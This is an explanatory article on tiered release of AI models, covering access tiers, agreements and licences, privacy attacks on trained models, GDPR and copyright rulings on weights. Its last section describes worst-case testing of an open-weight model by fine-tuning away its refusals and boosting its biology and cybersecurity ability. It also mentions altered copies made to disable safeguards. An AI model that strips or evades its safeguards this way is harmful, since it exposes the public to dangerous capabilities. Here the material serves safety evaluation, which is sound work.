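# Tiered release of AI models: in-house use, vetted partners under NDA and research-use licences

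## What can be released, to whom and on what terms

Tiered release means giving different people different degrees of access to the same AI model. A developer can keep a model for its own staff, share it with a few outside partners who promise secrecy, license it to researchers, let people use it over the internet, or post it for anyone to download. Each tier is defined by who gets the model, which parts of it they get, and on what terms.

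Restricted release became common among language model developers after OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) charted the systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open, while more powerful ones, especially those from large companies, tended to be closed. Open models have since narrowed the gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science on AI risks, estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best downloadable ones. Developers may now be deciding whether to publish a model that is close to the state of the art.

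### The parts of a model

The core of a trained model is its weights, a very long list of numbers. According to NTIA, the US government's agency for telecommunications and information policy, the weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, and training sets their values using many examples. Anyone else who obtains a copy of the weights has the result of that training without having paid for it. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

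Weights need a program, called inference code, to load them and carry out the arithmetic. Other code cleans the training data, runs the training and measures the results. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of an expert meeting, counts datasets, code and weights as the three main artifacts of a model and splits each of them further. The datasets include the bulk material for the first round of training, smaller sets for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new data), records of which answers people prefer, and test questions. The weights include the base model, checkpoints from partway through training, versions for particular tasks, and compressed copies. There is also documentation, including a model card, which gives technical details, intended uses and test results, and a datasheet, which describes how the developer gathered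 and prepared the data.

A developer can release a model's weights, inference code, training code and training data separately because they are separate files with different uses. An outsider can run the model with only the weights and inference code, but needs the training data, or an honest description of it, to find out whether the model learned from private medical records. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) explains that training code lets an outsider rebuild the architecture and train it from scratch. Doing so also takes data and a great deal of computing power. Solaiman notes that developers may withhold data because of intellectual property, consent or privacy, and training code and settings because of competition or the danger of misuse.

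One model can therefore sit on several tiers at once. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, is an example. Anyone may use the code for running it under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence. Google DeepMind provides the weights only on request, at its sole discretion and under separate terms, and users may not get them from a third party. The company also runs a website for non-commercial use, with a narrower choice of molecules. The reference databases have their own licences because other institutions built them.

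Swiss developers released *Apertus 1.5* (2026) much more openly, with weights, training code and evaluation code under Apache 2.0 and every training dataset public. They do not distribute all the data themselves, but users can get third-party datasets from the original providers. In the fine-tuning mixture that the developers do publish, each component keeps its source licence.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call any such model "open source", usually incorrectly. Open source also implies access to the code, access to the data or at least good documentation of it, and freedom to use, study, modify and share the model for any purpose. Experts still disagree about exactly which components the term requires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that Meta's Llama models typically do not qualify, because they come with restrictive licences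 and without training code.

### Five tiers

On the most restricted tier, in-house only, nobody outside the developer can use the model, and outsiders may not know it exists. If the developer announces the model, outsiders see the examples the developer picks. Solaiman mentions demonstrations that showed only animals or human silhouettes, from which outsiders could learn little about a system's wider abilities or social effects.

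The next tier admits vetted partners, which are named outside organisations or researchers the developer has approved beforehand. They sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep shared material or information confidential. Their access to the model varies widely. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths of access for outside safety testers. With black-box access, a tester can send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities behind the model's choice of words. White-box access gives full access to the model, including its internal activations and the ability to fine-tune it. Deeper access makes a tester less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also gives a careless or dishonest tester more to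 leak. Developers can offer some of the grey-box and white-box tools through an interface without handing over the model's weights, which researchers call structured access. Testers' time with a model can also be limited. Two evaluators, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A research-use licence permits research and forbids commercial or other uses. It often comes with gating, where people must identify themselves, accept terms or get approval before they can download the weights. Hugging Face runs a widely used platform for sharing models, and its *Hub documentation* describes two modes for gated collections. By default, the platform admits anyone who agrees to share contact information, but developers can choose to review each request manually. The default gives the developer a list of contacts but little protection. *Beyond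 the Binary* (2026) favours stricter gating for models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value, with downloads limited to credentialed researchers. Gating can also accompany a permissive licence, as with *Apertus 1.5*, whose developers gate weights released under Apache 2.0.

General hosted access keeps the model on the developer's servers and lets the public use it through a website or an API (application programming interface, which lets other software send requests). The developer can log activity, limit the number of requests, block accounts and fix a fault for all users at once. Some developers also let customers fine-tune the model through the API. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can override safeguards even though the weights stay on the developer's servers. It adds that a host can change a model without notice.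 Researchers may then be unable to reproduce earlier results.

With open weights, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines, look inside it and alter it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that some research into how models work internally requires this access. Users with confidential data also benefit because they can keep the data on their premises. Open weights may still carry conditions. For example, the language model BLOOM has a behavioural-use licence, which allows general use but forbids listed harmful uses.

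| Tier | Who gets what | Can the developer watch use? | Can it withdraw access? | What outsiders can study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house only | Staff, or some of them; nobody outside | Yes | Yes | Only what the developer chooses to publish |
| Vetted partners under NDA | Named partners; hosted access of varying depth, or a copy of the weights | Yes if hosted; not if the partner holds a copy | Yes if hosted; a copy only with the partner's cooperation | Outputs, and internals where the agreement allows; the NDA may limit what they publish |
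| Research-use licence with gated download | Registered or approved researchers; weights and usually inference code | No; it knows only who downloaded | It can refuse newcomers and end a licence, but cannot remove copies | Internals, behaviour and the effects of fine-tuning; training data only if released |
| General hosted access | Any eligible user; answers through a website or API, sometimes fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, for one user or for all | Mostly inputs and outputs |
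| Open weights | Anyone; weights and usually inference code | No, where users run it themselves | No | The same as with a gated download, without asking permission |

The tiers run roughly from the smallest audience to the largest, but a larger audience does not always mean less control. The developer decides who may use the model and whether copies leave its servers, and the second decision has more effect on what it can still do if something goes wrong. A company with millions of users on hosted access can cut off any of them the same day, while a laboratory that has sent its weights to forty research groups cannot be sure of recovering a single copy.

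### Solaiman's gradient, and who can use what is available

Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, proposed the best-known scale of this kind. Her six levels are fully closed (the in-house tier), gradual or staged release, hosted access, cloud-based or API access, downloadable, and fully open. She separates hosted access from API access because an API allows more research, whereas the five tiers combine them because the developer keeps the weights in both cases. Staged release is more a schedule than a level, because the developer widens access in planned steps, with time between them to look for harm.

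The largest difference is that her scheme has no separate level for partners and researchers. She treats gating as an option that a developer can add to hosted, API or downloadable access, which is a more exact description. The five tiers are more practical because they match the arrangements people negotiate, which combine an audience, a form of access and a contract. Her top level also fits some recent releases badly. A fully open system, by her definition, cannot have a gate, but *Apertus 1.5* combines public data and a permissive licence with gated distribution.

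*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) raises the more basic objection that schemes like Solaiman's describe a developer's decisions about its own interface. Developers usually make these decisions now, but the paper proposes tiers based on the user's purpose, with regulators in charge.

The gradient does not cover whether people can use the components a release makes available. Solaiman and colleagues addressed this in 2025 by dividing usable access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces and skill) and utility (whether the model does what the user needs, for instance in the user's language).

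By their figures, Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, takes up 405 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter and 810 at its original precision of two bytes. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000 in early 2025. The full-precision model needs eleven chips, or twelve to handle its longest permitted input, which adds 123 gigabytes. Twelve chips cost $300,000, before servers and electricity. Full fine-tuning takes 3.25 terabytes, which by the same arithmetic means about 41 chips and a million dollars. Anthropic charged $3 for reading a million tokens (fragments of words) with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model, so a small research group could more easily use that model than run Llama 3.1 405B.

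The purchase price of chips overstates the barrier, because users can rent them by the hour, compress the model or pay another company to host it, and cheaper methods of fine-tuning exist. Solaiman and colleagues mention a small offshoot of DeepSeek's R1 model that runs on a personal computer. Cost keeps out bad actors as well as good ones, and Tse and colleagues infer that the misuse risk from the largest open models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. This safeguard will weaken as computing gets cheaper, because the weights stay in circulation.

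### Why a downloaded copy cannot be recalled

Model weights are stored as files, and the 405-gigabyte version of Llama fits on a portable hard drive. Anyone who downloads it has a complete copy that runs without any contact with the developer, so the developer cannot stop its use by closing an account. Under hosted access, the user receives only the model's answers, and the developer can end the use by switching off the server.

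A developer can delete the file from its own site and ask sharing platforms to do the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but determined ones can find copies that others have saved or posted elsewhere. Some releases never had a single source to shut down. Mistral AI, for example, published its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a protocol in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another. NTIA notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well takedown requests work. Developers can at least send those requests to the data centre's operator.

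Developers can't ensure that every copy of an open-weight model is repaired. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, has more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). If someone found a serious flaw in it, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but each user would decide whether to install it. People also share altered copies of open-weight models, including thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

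Solaiman calls gating unreliable as a technical mechanism for downloadable systems, because researchers share files within their own circles and the developer cannot fully monitor this sharing. She still thinks gating is a worthwhile obstacle. Developers can also embed an identifying pattern in the weights to help trace where a model has spread, but nobody has yet made such patterns reliably survive modification.

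Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can release a restricted model more widely later, but cannot restrict it again once it is published. Waiting at a restricted tier still has drawbacks, mainly for the researchers and users who go without the model.

### What an NDA, a data use agreement and a licence each bind

Once a copy of a model has left the developer's servers, the developer relies largely on recipients' promises to control it. These promises commonly take three forms, each of which restricts different things.

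An NDA binds the recipient to secrecy. The UK Intellectual Property Office, in *Non-disclosure agreements* (2015), advises limiting use of the information to a permitted purpose and defining that purpose as precisely as possible, because the owner can widen it later but cannot narrow it. Confidentiality commonly lasts three or five years, after which the recipient may use and disclose the information. Nobody can enforce an NDA over information that has become public. A partner that still has a model's weights when the term ends may therefore be free to use them, unless the agreement also required deletion, and if one partner leaks the weights, the NDAs with all the others can become unenforceable.

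HHS, the US health department, defines a data use agreement as the document that sets the terms on which a provider supplies nonpublic data and a recipient uses them. Its 2023 template covers more than secrecy, with clauses on permitted purposes, linkage with other data, reuse, disclosure to others, return or destruction, approval of publications, and on-site inspection. In AI, the developer is often the recipient, so the agreement restricts what the developer can do with the data.

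The Intellectual Property Office's *Licensing intellectual property* describes a licence as permission from the owner of a right to do something that would otherwise infringe that right. A licence can set conditions on use without keeping anything secret, so a developer can attach one to a public download. The developer must have rights to license.

The clauses of an agreement, rather than its title, show what kind of agreement it is and what the recipient has promised. Harvard University's *Guidance on Data Use Agreements* (2021) warns that data providers may call a data use agreement a licence agreement, a confidentiality agreement, an NDA or a memorandum of understanding.

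A data use agreement, an NDA and a research-use licence can all apply to one model. Suppose a hospital gives a company patient scans, and the company trains a diagnostic model on them, lets a second hospital test it in confidence, and then offers the weights to researchers. The data use agreement covers the scans, the NDA covers the test, and the licence covers the download. The researchers never signed the data use agreement, but if it forbids the company to pass on anything made from the scans, the company would breach the agreement by offering researchers the weights, even under a carefully written licence.

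## Checking what the training data allow

The hospital's agreement in that example limited the release before anyone considered how a researcher might misuse the model. Training data often limit releases in this way. The developer may have promised the supplier not to pass on anything made from the data. Even without such a promise, the weights may hold personal details that privacy law protects, or copies of someone else's work. Each source of data sets its own limit on how widely the model can be released, and a model trained on several sources is subject to the strictest. Separately, developers remove hazardous material from training data to limit what the model can do.

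### Data held under an agreement

PhysioNet, run by MIT's Laboratory for Computational Physiology, supplies medical data to researchers, including a collection of hospital records called MIMIC. Its *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) asks users to treat any model derived from these records as containing sensitive information. Anyone who wants to share such a model should do so on PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the source data. The widest release tier open to these models is therefore a gated download for research, even if a model seems harmless.

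This rule has a weaker basis for models than for data. Users who accept PhysioNet's Credentialed Health Data License agree not to share access to the restricted data with anyone else and to use it only for scientific research. These duties continue after either side ends the agreement. But the licence doesn't mention models, and PhysioNet published its rule on them as a guideline. A developer who posted MIMIC-trained weights publicly could argue that weights are not data. PhysioNet could reply that a model that can reproduce patients' notes gives its users access to them. The outcome might depend on how much the model had memorised, so a developer who wants a wider release would do better to get written permission before training.

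The same licence requires users to contribute the code behind their publications to an open repository, so one project can have public code and restricted weights.

An agreement can also rule out a method of training. In *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), PhysioNet says that users may not share the data with third parties by sending it through an API, and strongly recommends models that run locally. Researchers who use a cloud service anyway must make sure that the provider does not retain the data, let its staff review it or train on it. Fine-tuning a company's hosted model on MIMIC would be hard under these conditions, because the company has to hold the records at least during training. The developer could therefore breach the agreement before there was a model to release.

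Stanford researchers put a clinical model on Hugging Face, a general platform, and applied the data's conditions to it. Visitors can list the model's files but cannot open them until they accept the licence for EHRSHOT, a Stanford collection of health records. They must also complete a research ethics course from the training provider CITI, supply a link that verifies their certificate, and agree not to use the model in experiments that harm human subjects. The certificate protects patients only if someone checks the link, which would not happen if access were granted automatically.

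### The release check in a secure research environment

Some suppliers never hand over their data. Researchers instead work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system from which they can take only results that its staff have approved. Staff have long experience of checking tables and averages, but a trained model is harder to check because its weights may hold details of individual patients in a form nobody can read. Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* that researchers could already train models in such environments but could not export them, so others could not reproduce their results. The team built SACRO-ML, a set of free software tools, to help staff decide which models can be released.

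The check begins before training. Researchers use adapted versions of standard machine learning software, which compare their settings with limits in a file that only the environment's staff can change. One limit applies to decision trees, which sort patients into smaller and smaller groups and make a prediction for each. By default, the standard software allows a group of one, which may amount to a description of a single patient. Staff can set a higher minimum, and the adapted software warns any researcher who goes below it. For some models, it also switches on differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much one person's data can change the result.

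*A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models* (Preen and Smith, 2025) tested whether such early warnings work. Preen and Smith trained tree-based models with many combinations of settings and attacked each one. The ranking of settings by risk stayed much the same from one dataset to another, and accurate models were no riskier than inaccurate ones, so researchers can often avoid a dangerous setting with little loss of accuracy. Preen and Smith also apply an older statistical rule that a regression model needs at least ten more records than adjustable parameters. By that rule, a neural network with a million weights would need more than a million patients, so large networks will usually need closer examination.

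After training, the software attacks the model to find out what it reveals about the training data. The main attack, LiRA, is a form of membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in that data. It relies on models often doing slightly better on records they were trained on. LiRA trains many similar models, some with a particular patient's record and some without it, and compares how well they predict that patient. It then checks which group the real model resembles more. Preen and Smith trained 100 comparison models per attack and repeated the attack on ten random divisions of the data for every combination of settings.

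A second attack estimates the worst case. It learns to separate training records from other records using the real model's outputs on both, labelled to show which are which. No outsider would have this information, but Smith and colleagues include the attack because the environment cannot control what methods people invent after a model has left it.

A third attack tries to fill in a missing fact. If a record lacks the patient's diagnosis, for example, the attack tests every possible diagnosis and picks the one that makes the model most confident. If none stands out, it makes no guess. The software runs the attack on training records and on records not used in training, then divides the first success rate by the second. If the attack succeeded on 12% of training records and 8% of the others, the ratio would be 1.5. A model that had learned only general patterns would have a ratio of about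 one, because those patterns apply equally to both groups. Smith and colleagues count any ratio above one as a leak.

Finally, the software writes a report and a member of staff decides whether to release the model. Preen and Smith suggest giving that person the probability that random guessing would have scored as well as the attack did. They stress that their quick checks can justify refusing a model but cannot certify one as safe. If staff refuse, the researcher can retrain with stricter settings or leave the model inside the environment, where only approved users can work with it.

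### How much a membership attack proves

An attack's success depends heavily on how many people the attacker has to consider. Suppose a model's training data include 10,000 people, and an attack finds 5% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. One attacker searches a population of 1,000,000 that includes those 10,000, while another has a list of 20,000 candidates, half of whom are in the training data.

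| | Searching 1,000,000 people | Searching 20,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Members correctly flagged | 500 | 500 |
| Non-members | 990,000 | 10,000 |
| Non-members wrongly flagged | 990 | 10 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a member | 500 ÷ 1,490 = 34% | 500 ÷ 510 = 98% |

The share of flagged candidates who are members is *pT* ÷ (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*), where *p* is the share of all candidates who are members, *T* is the share of members the attack flags, and *F* is the share of non-members it flags.

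Researchers usually test attacks on groups in which half the candidates are members, as in the right-hand column. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, argue that this exaggerates the danger. They recalculated published results assuming that 10% of candidates are members, and called an attack reliable if at least 95% of the people it flagged were members. The attack in the example would score 85% and fail. Of the 61 combinations of attack and dataset they reviewed, 16 passed.

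They also found that many experiments used models nobody would deploy. In 27 of the 37 combinations where they could measure overfitting, the model did more than ten percentage points better on its training data than on new data. They classed eight of the 13 attacks as needing a lot of computation. No attack was both reliable and computationally practical against a competitive model that did not overfit. They conclude that developers who add noise to defend against membership inference may be giving up accuracy for little benefit, and in medicine even a 1% drop can have serious consequences.

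Jebreel and colleagues also object more generally that membership inference rarely reveals a new fact about someone. If the training data cover only part of a population, an attacker with a partial description of a person cannot be sure that a matching record belongs to that person. If the data cover everyone, membership is no secret. This argument applies to facts inside the record but not to cases where membership is itself the secret, as they acknowledge with the example of a model trained only on patients with HIV.

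The critique is a good reason to distrust high accuracy figures from balanced tests, but a weak reason to skip the release check. An attacker who obtains a clinic's appointment list is much closer to the 98% case than to the 34% case. Even 34% is a large increase from the 1% chance that a randomly chosen person is a member, and an insurer might act on it. The argument that attacks need too much computing is weakest for the small models that hospitals often build. Jebreel and colleagues class any attack that needs two or more extra models as computationally demanding, but training 100 small decision trees takes little computing.

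### When weights count as personal data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a developer may share anonymous data freely but needs a legal basis for sharing personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, issued an opinion on how this applies to AI models. LexBlog reported that the opinion rejected the "Hamburg thesis", the view of Hamburg's regulator that language models do not store personal data. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract that data from it.

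The board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) give a fuller test. Data are anonymous if nobody can identify a person in them by means they are reasonably likely to use. The answer can differ between recipients, so a research institute that cannot tell whose records it holds may have anonymous data, while the hospital that supplied them still has personal data. Public consultation on the draft ends on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

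The release tier therefore affects whether a model is anonymous. A developer that gives a model to one partner can assess what that partner knows and could find out, but one that publishes the weights has to consider anyone who might download them, including journalists, criminals and the patients' relatives.

The EDPB accepts contract terms, such as those in an NDA, only as a supplement to technical measures. It generally assumes that people will obey a legal prohibition on identifying someone, but it does not assume the same of a contractual prohibition, because the parties can revise or ignore a contract. If the partner is likely to pass the model to someone who could identify people, the model counts as personal data both for that transfer and for the partner.

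The standard also protects every individual, so a dataset of a million people is not anonymous if an attack works on one of them. An attack can succeed by revealing membership alone, as in one of the board's examples, where an analyst works out from supposedly anonymous data that someone called Alex belongs to a rowing club.

To decide whether a model reveals something about a person, the board suggests comparing a version trained on that person's records with one trained without them. An inference about the person relies on their data if it works only with the first version, and comes from a general pattern if it works equally well with both. For example, a bank's model may predict that a new applicant will default on a loan even though the applicant's data were never in the training set.

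Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, examined what this comparison would mean for a developer about to release a model. The draft leaves open whether to assess the weights or the model's answers. An attacker who has the weights can run unlimited queries and inspect the model directly. If the developer hosts the model instead, it can cap queries and return only a label, such as "high risk", without the probability behind it. These limits reduce the danger, but some attacks work with labels alone, and an attacker can spread queries over many accounts.

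An attack may also fail only because the test was too weak. Brännvall and colleagues describe a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. If a developer runs it on 1,000 training records, one flag will appear by chance on average, and two or three more would not stand out. The test could therefore miss a leak that affects several people, although the EDPB's standard requires protection for each of them. Brännvall and colleagues recommend that developers first try a test on models with known leaks, to learn how small a leak it can detect, and that someone independent of the release decision run the test.

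Differential privacy puts a mathematical upper limit on what any attacker can learn about one person's data. A successful attack gives a lower limit, and the real leak lies between the two. For large models, the noise needed for a strict limit often makes predictions too imprecise to be useful. Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has said how strict the limit must be.

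Some regulators rely mainly on documents. Findata, the Finnish authority for the secondary use of health data, asks applicants to fill in a questionnaire before a model leaves its secure environment, and attack testing is one of many questions. A questionnaire may be reasonable for a formula with a few coefficients based on thousands of patients, but it provides little evidence about a large neural network.

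The timing of these checks matters most for weights, because the developer cannot recall or repair released copies when someone publishes a better attack. It can retrain or withdraw a hosted model, although users keep the answers they already have. If a patient withdraws consent and asks the developer to erase their data, the developer cannot remove that patient's influence from released copies. If it has deleted the training data, it may not even be able to test how much the model reveals about the patient. It should therefore run its tests while it still has the data, and keep the results.

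### Copyright and the contents of the weights

In November 2025, two European courts ruled on whether a model's weights contain copies of the works in its training data. The High Court in London rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, on 4 November. The Regional Court in Munich ruled for GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, against OpenAI on 11 November.

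The Munich case was about song lyrics. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright*, people could retrieve them with simple prompts, such as asking for the text of a named song. The lyrics were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. The court concluded that the works were fixed in the model's weights, and it did not require GEMA to identify which weights held them. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, explains that the court found one act of copying in the model and another in its answers. German law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, but the court applied it only to the copies that developers make when they assemble training data.

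The court held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because it had chosen the data, trained the model and continued to run it, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*. OpenAI had argued that users cause the outputs by writing the prompts. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* reported that the court also granted an injunction, ordered OpenAI to disclose information and left the amount of damages for later.

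The London case was narrower. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability AI trained the model in the UK. It still argued that Stability AI had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by distributing the weights there. Getty claimed the weights qualified because making them in the UK would have infringed its copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). The judge disagreed, finding that the model did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs.

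The Munich and London courts had different evidence before them, although The Decoder describes their rulings as directly contradictory. In Munich, users could retrieve the lyrics from the model. In London, Tobitt (2025) reports, Getty argued that an infringing copy need not contain an actual copy, so its case did not depend on finding a photograph in the weights. An English court might decide differently about a model that reproduced a picture on request.

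Neither ruling has settled the law. Meese's report for the European Audiovisual Observatory noted that the Munich judgment was not final and that OpenAI would very likely appeal. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on a legal blog, suggests a possible ground for appeal. EU law allows the incidental inclusion of a work in other material, which might cover rare and unintended memorisation. In London, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal, calling the point "both novel and important" (transcript of *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, The National Archives). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that Getty was about to put its case to the Court of Appeal.

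In the American case *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued over the use of their books to train Llama. An expert used prompts designed to make the model recite its training data, but could not get it to produce more than fifty words and punctuation marks. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the judge treated this result as evidence about harm to the market for the books and did not decide whether the model's weights were copies.

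A developer can prepare for either outcome by trying to extract protected works before release, using both simple prompts and prompts designed to defeat safeguards. If the tests extract little, the developer has a reasonable defence in all three countries. If they extract whole works, the developer can at least filter the answers when it hosts the model, whereas anyone with the weights can run the model without the filter. Under the Munich court's reasoning, neither filtering nor keeping the model in-house would cure the infringement, because the court found an unlawful copy in the model itself. The developer would need a licence from the rights holders or a new model trained to memorise less.

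Hosted access also makes the developer responsible for what the model produces. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini models reproduce news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The court may not follow the adviser's opinion.

### Whether a non-commercial licence carries over

Many datasets have licences that forbid commercial use. If a university trains a model on photographs under such a licence and a company then asks for the weights, it is disputed whether the restriction applies to the company. The answer depends partly on whether the weights contain copies of the photographs, and courts in Munich and London have disagreed on whether model weights can contain copies of training data.

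If the weights contain copies of the photographs, the company receives them with the weights. It then needs further permission, because the photographers permitted only non-commercial copying. If the weights contain no copies, the licence controls much less, and a company that runs the model without copying any photographs may not need permission. *Apertus 1.5* seems to take a similar view, since it does not extend the source licences of its fine-tuning data to the weights.

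Training raises a separate issue, because the developer copies the data to train on them even if the finished model holds no copies. A company that copies data licensed only for non-commercial use to build a product needs either permission or a legal exception. If an exception covers the copying, the developer does not need the licence, and the licence's conditions may not matter. However, a developer that clicked "accept" on terms of use may still be bound by them as a contract, and they can explicitly cover models.

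If data restrictions never carried over to the model, a company could pay a university to train on non-commercial data and then use the weights in its own products. If they always did, one restricted file among billions could limit the use of a whole model, even if the model had learned nothing recognisable from it. A developer can avoid the question by releasing the model for research only or by retraining without the restricted data. It can also ask the owner for wider permission, which is practical for one photo archive but not for a million websites.

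### Data of unknown origin

Developers often inherit datasets without knowing whether the people in them consented or who owns the material. A licence label on a sharing platform does not settle this, because the uploader may have had no right to license the data.

A developer that does not know where its training data came from still faces legal risk. The EDPB advised in 2024 that unlawful use of personal data in developing a model can affect whether the developer may lawfully deploy it, unless the model is anonymous (SCL, *EDPB issues opinion on AI models*). A developer that cannot show where its personal data came from therefore has to show that the model does not reveal them, and faces the testing difficulties that Brännvall and colleagues describe.

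Data of unknown origin are easiest to deal with before training, when the developer can still leave them out. After training, the developer can look for the original supplier and, if that fails, train a version without the doubtful source. If performance barely changes, it can release the second version and drop the first. If the source turns out to be essential, the developer should assume the most restrictive plausible origin. For example, it should treat a folder of unexplained medical notes as confidential patient records and a collection of scanned novels as copyrighted.

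Meanwhile, the developer should choose a tier from which it can still withdraw the model. In-house use is the most cautious choice, although even that may be unlawful if the developer had no right to the data. Hosted access is defensible if the developer has run privacy and extraction tests and found no problems. Open weights are hard to justify because the developer could not act on a later complaint from a data owner or patient.

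### The widest defensible tier for each kind of data

The table separates limits that come from law, contract and judgement because a developer must handle each kind differently. A supplier can lift a contractual limit by agreeing to new terms, but a hospital cannot waive its patients' legal rights. Where the limit is a matter of judgement, better evidence may justify a wider release. The entries on personal data assume that the GDPR applies.

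| Training data | Widest defensible tier | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Permissively licensed or public-domain material without personal data | Open weights | Contract: any conditions in the licences, such as crediting the creator |
| Hospital records under an agreement like PhysioNet's | Research-use licence with gated download, on the source data's terms | Contract for the data; PhysioNet's guideline for models; judgement on whether the contract itself covers weights |
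| Data under an agreement that forbids sharing anything made from them | In-house only, unless the supplier agrees otherwise | Contract |
| Personal data, where the model fails a release check | In-house only, inside the secure environment | Law, and the environment's own rules |
| Personal data, where the model resists attacks but has no mathematical guarantee | Vetted partners using hosted access; general hosted access if the tests allowed for attackers among the public | Law sets the standard; judgement on whether the tests meet it |
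| Personal data, with strict differential privacy or a very simple model that passes its checks | Open weights | Law sets the standard; judgement on how strict the privacy limit must be |
| Copyrighted works that the model reproduces on request | No tier in Germany without a licence or retraining; elsewhere, hosted access with filtered answers | Law in Germany, from a judgment that was not final when reported; judgement elsewhere |
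| Copyrighted works that thorough testing fails to extract | Open weights | Judgement, while the law remains unsettled |
| Data under a non-commercial licence | Research-use licence with gated download | Judgement; contract if the terms mention models |
| Data of unknown origin | In-house only during tracing; general hosted access after clean privacy and extraction tests | Judgement; law may forbid even in-house use |

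## Testing what a recipient could do with the model

Even if the training data permit a wide release, the developer still needs to know what a recipient could do with the model, which depends on the form in which they receive it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as open weights in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tested it on long questions about creating a biological threat (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The ordinary version scored about zero because it refused to answer. A version they had trained further, to stop refusing and to do better at biology, beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. The ordinary version's score is poor evidence that the open weights are safe, because anyone who downloads them can attempt the same training.

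A developer that hosts a model can test it together with all the safeguards an outside user would have to get past, such as refusals, filters on questions and answers, and staff who close accounts. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that users may still find ways around these safeguards. Developers therefore also test hosted models without refusals, to see what would be exposed if the safeguards failed. Wallace and colleagues used such a version of o3, a hosted OpenAI model, to estimate the most that an attacker could get from it.

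A recipient who can download the weights can run the model without the filters and train away its refusals. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that tests of an open-weight model should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it, including fine-tuning. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Those figures are still useful, because default safeguards deter casual misuse even if an expert can remove them. Well-meaning users can also lose the safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* warns that small, apparently harmless changes during fine-tuning can weaken them without standard tests detecting it.

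If customers can fine-tune a hosted model, the developer should test what they could achieve through that service. A vetted partner with a copy of the weights can do anything the public could do with open weights. The NDA makes misuse less likely but doesn't change what the model can do, so the developer should run the worst-case test before sending the copy. It should also run that test before offering a gated download, because some copies will probably reach people it never approved.

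### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good infrastructure, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time. This attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further training on a finished one. To simulate this attacker, the team used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. They first removed nearly all refusals, with little loss of general ability. They then made two versions, neither of which OpenAI released. They made one as capable as possible in biology, with a web browser and expert data, and the other as capable as possible in cybersecurity.

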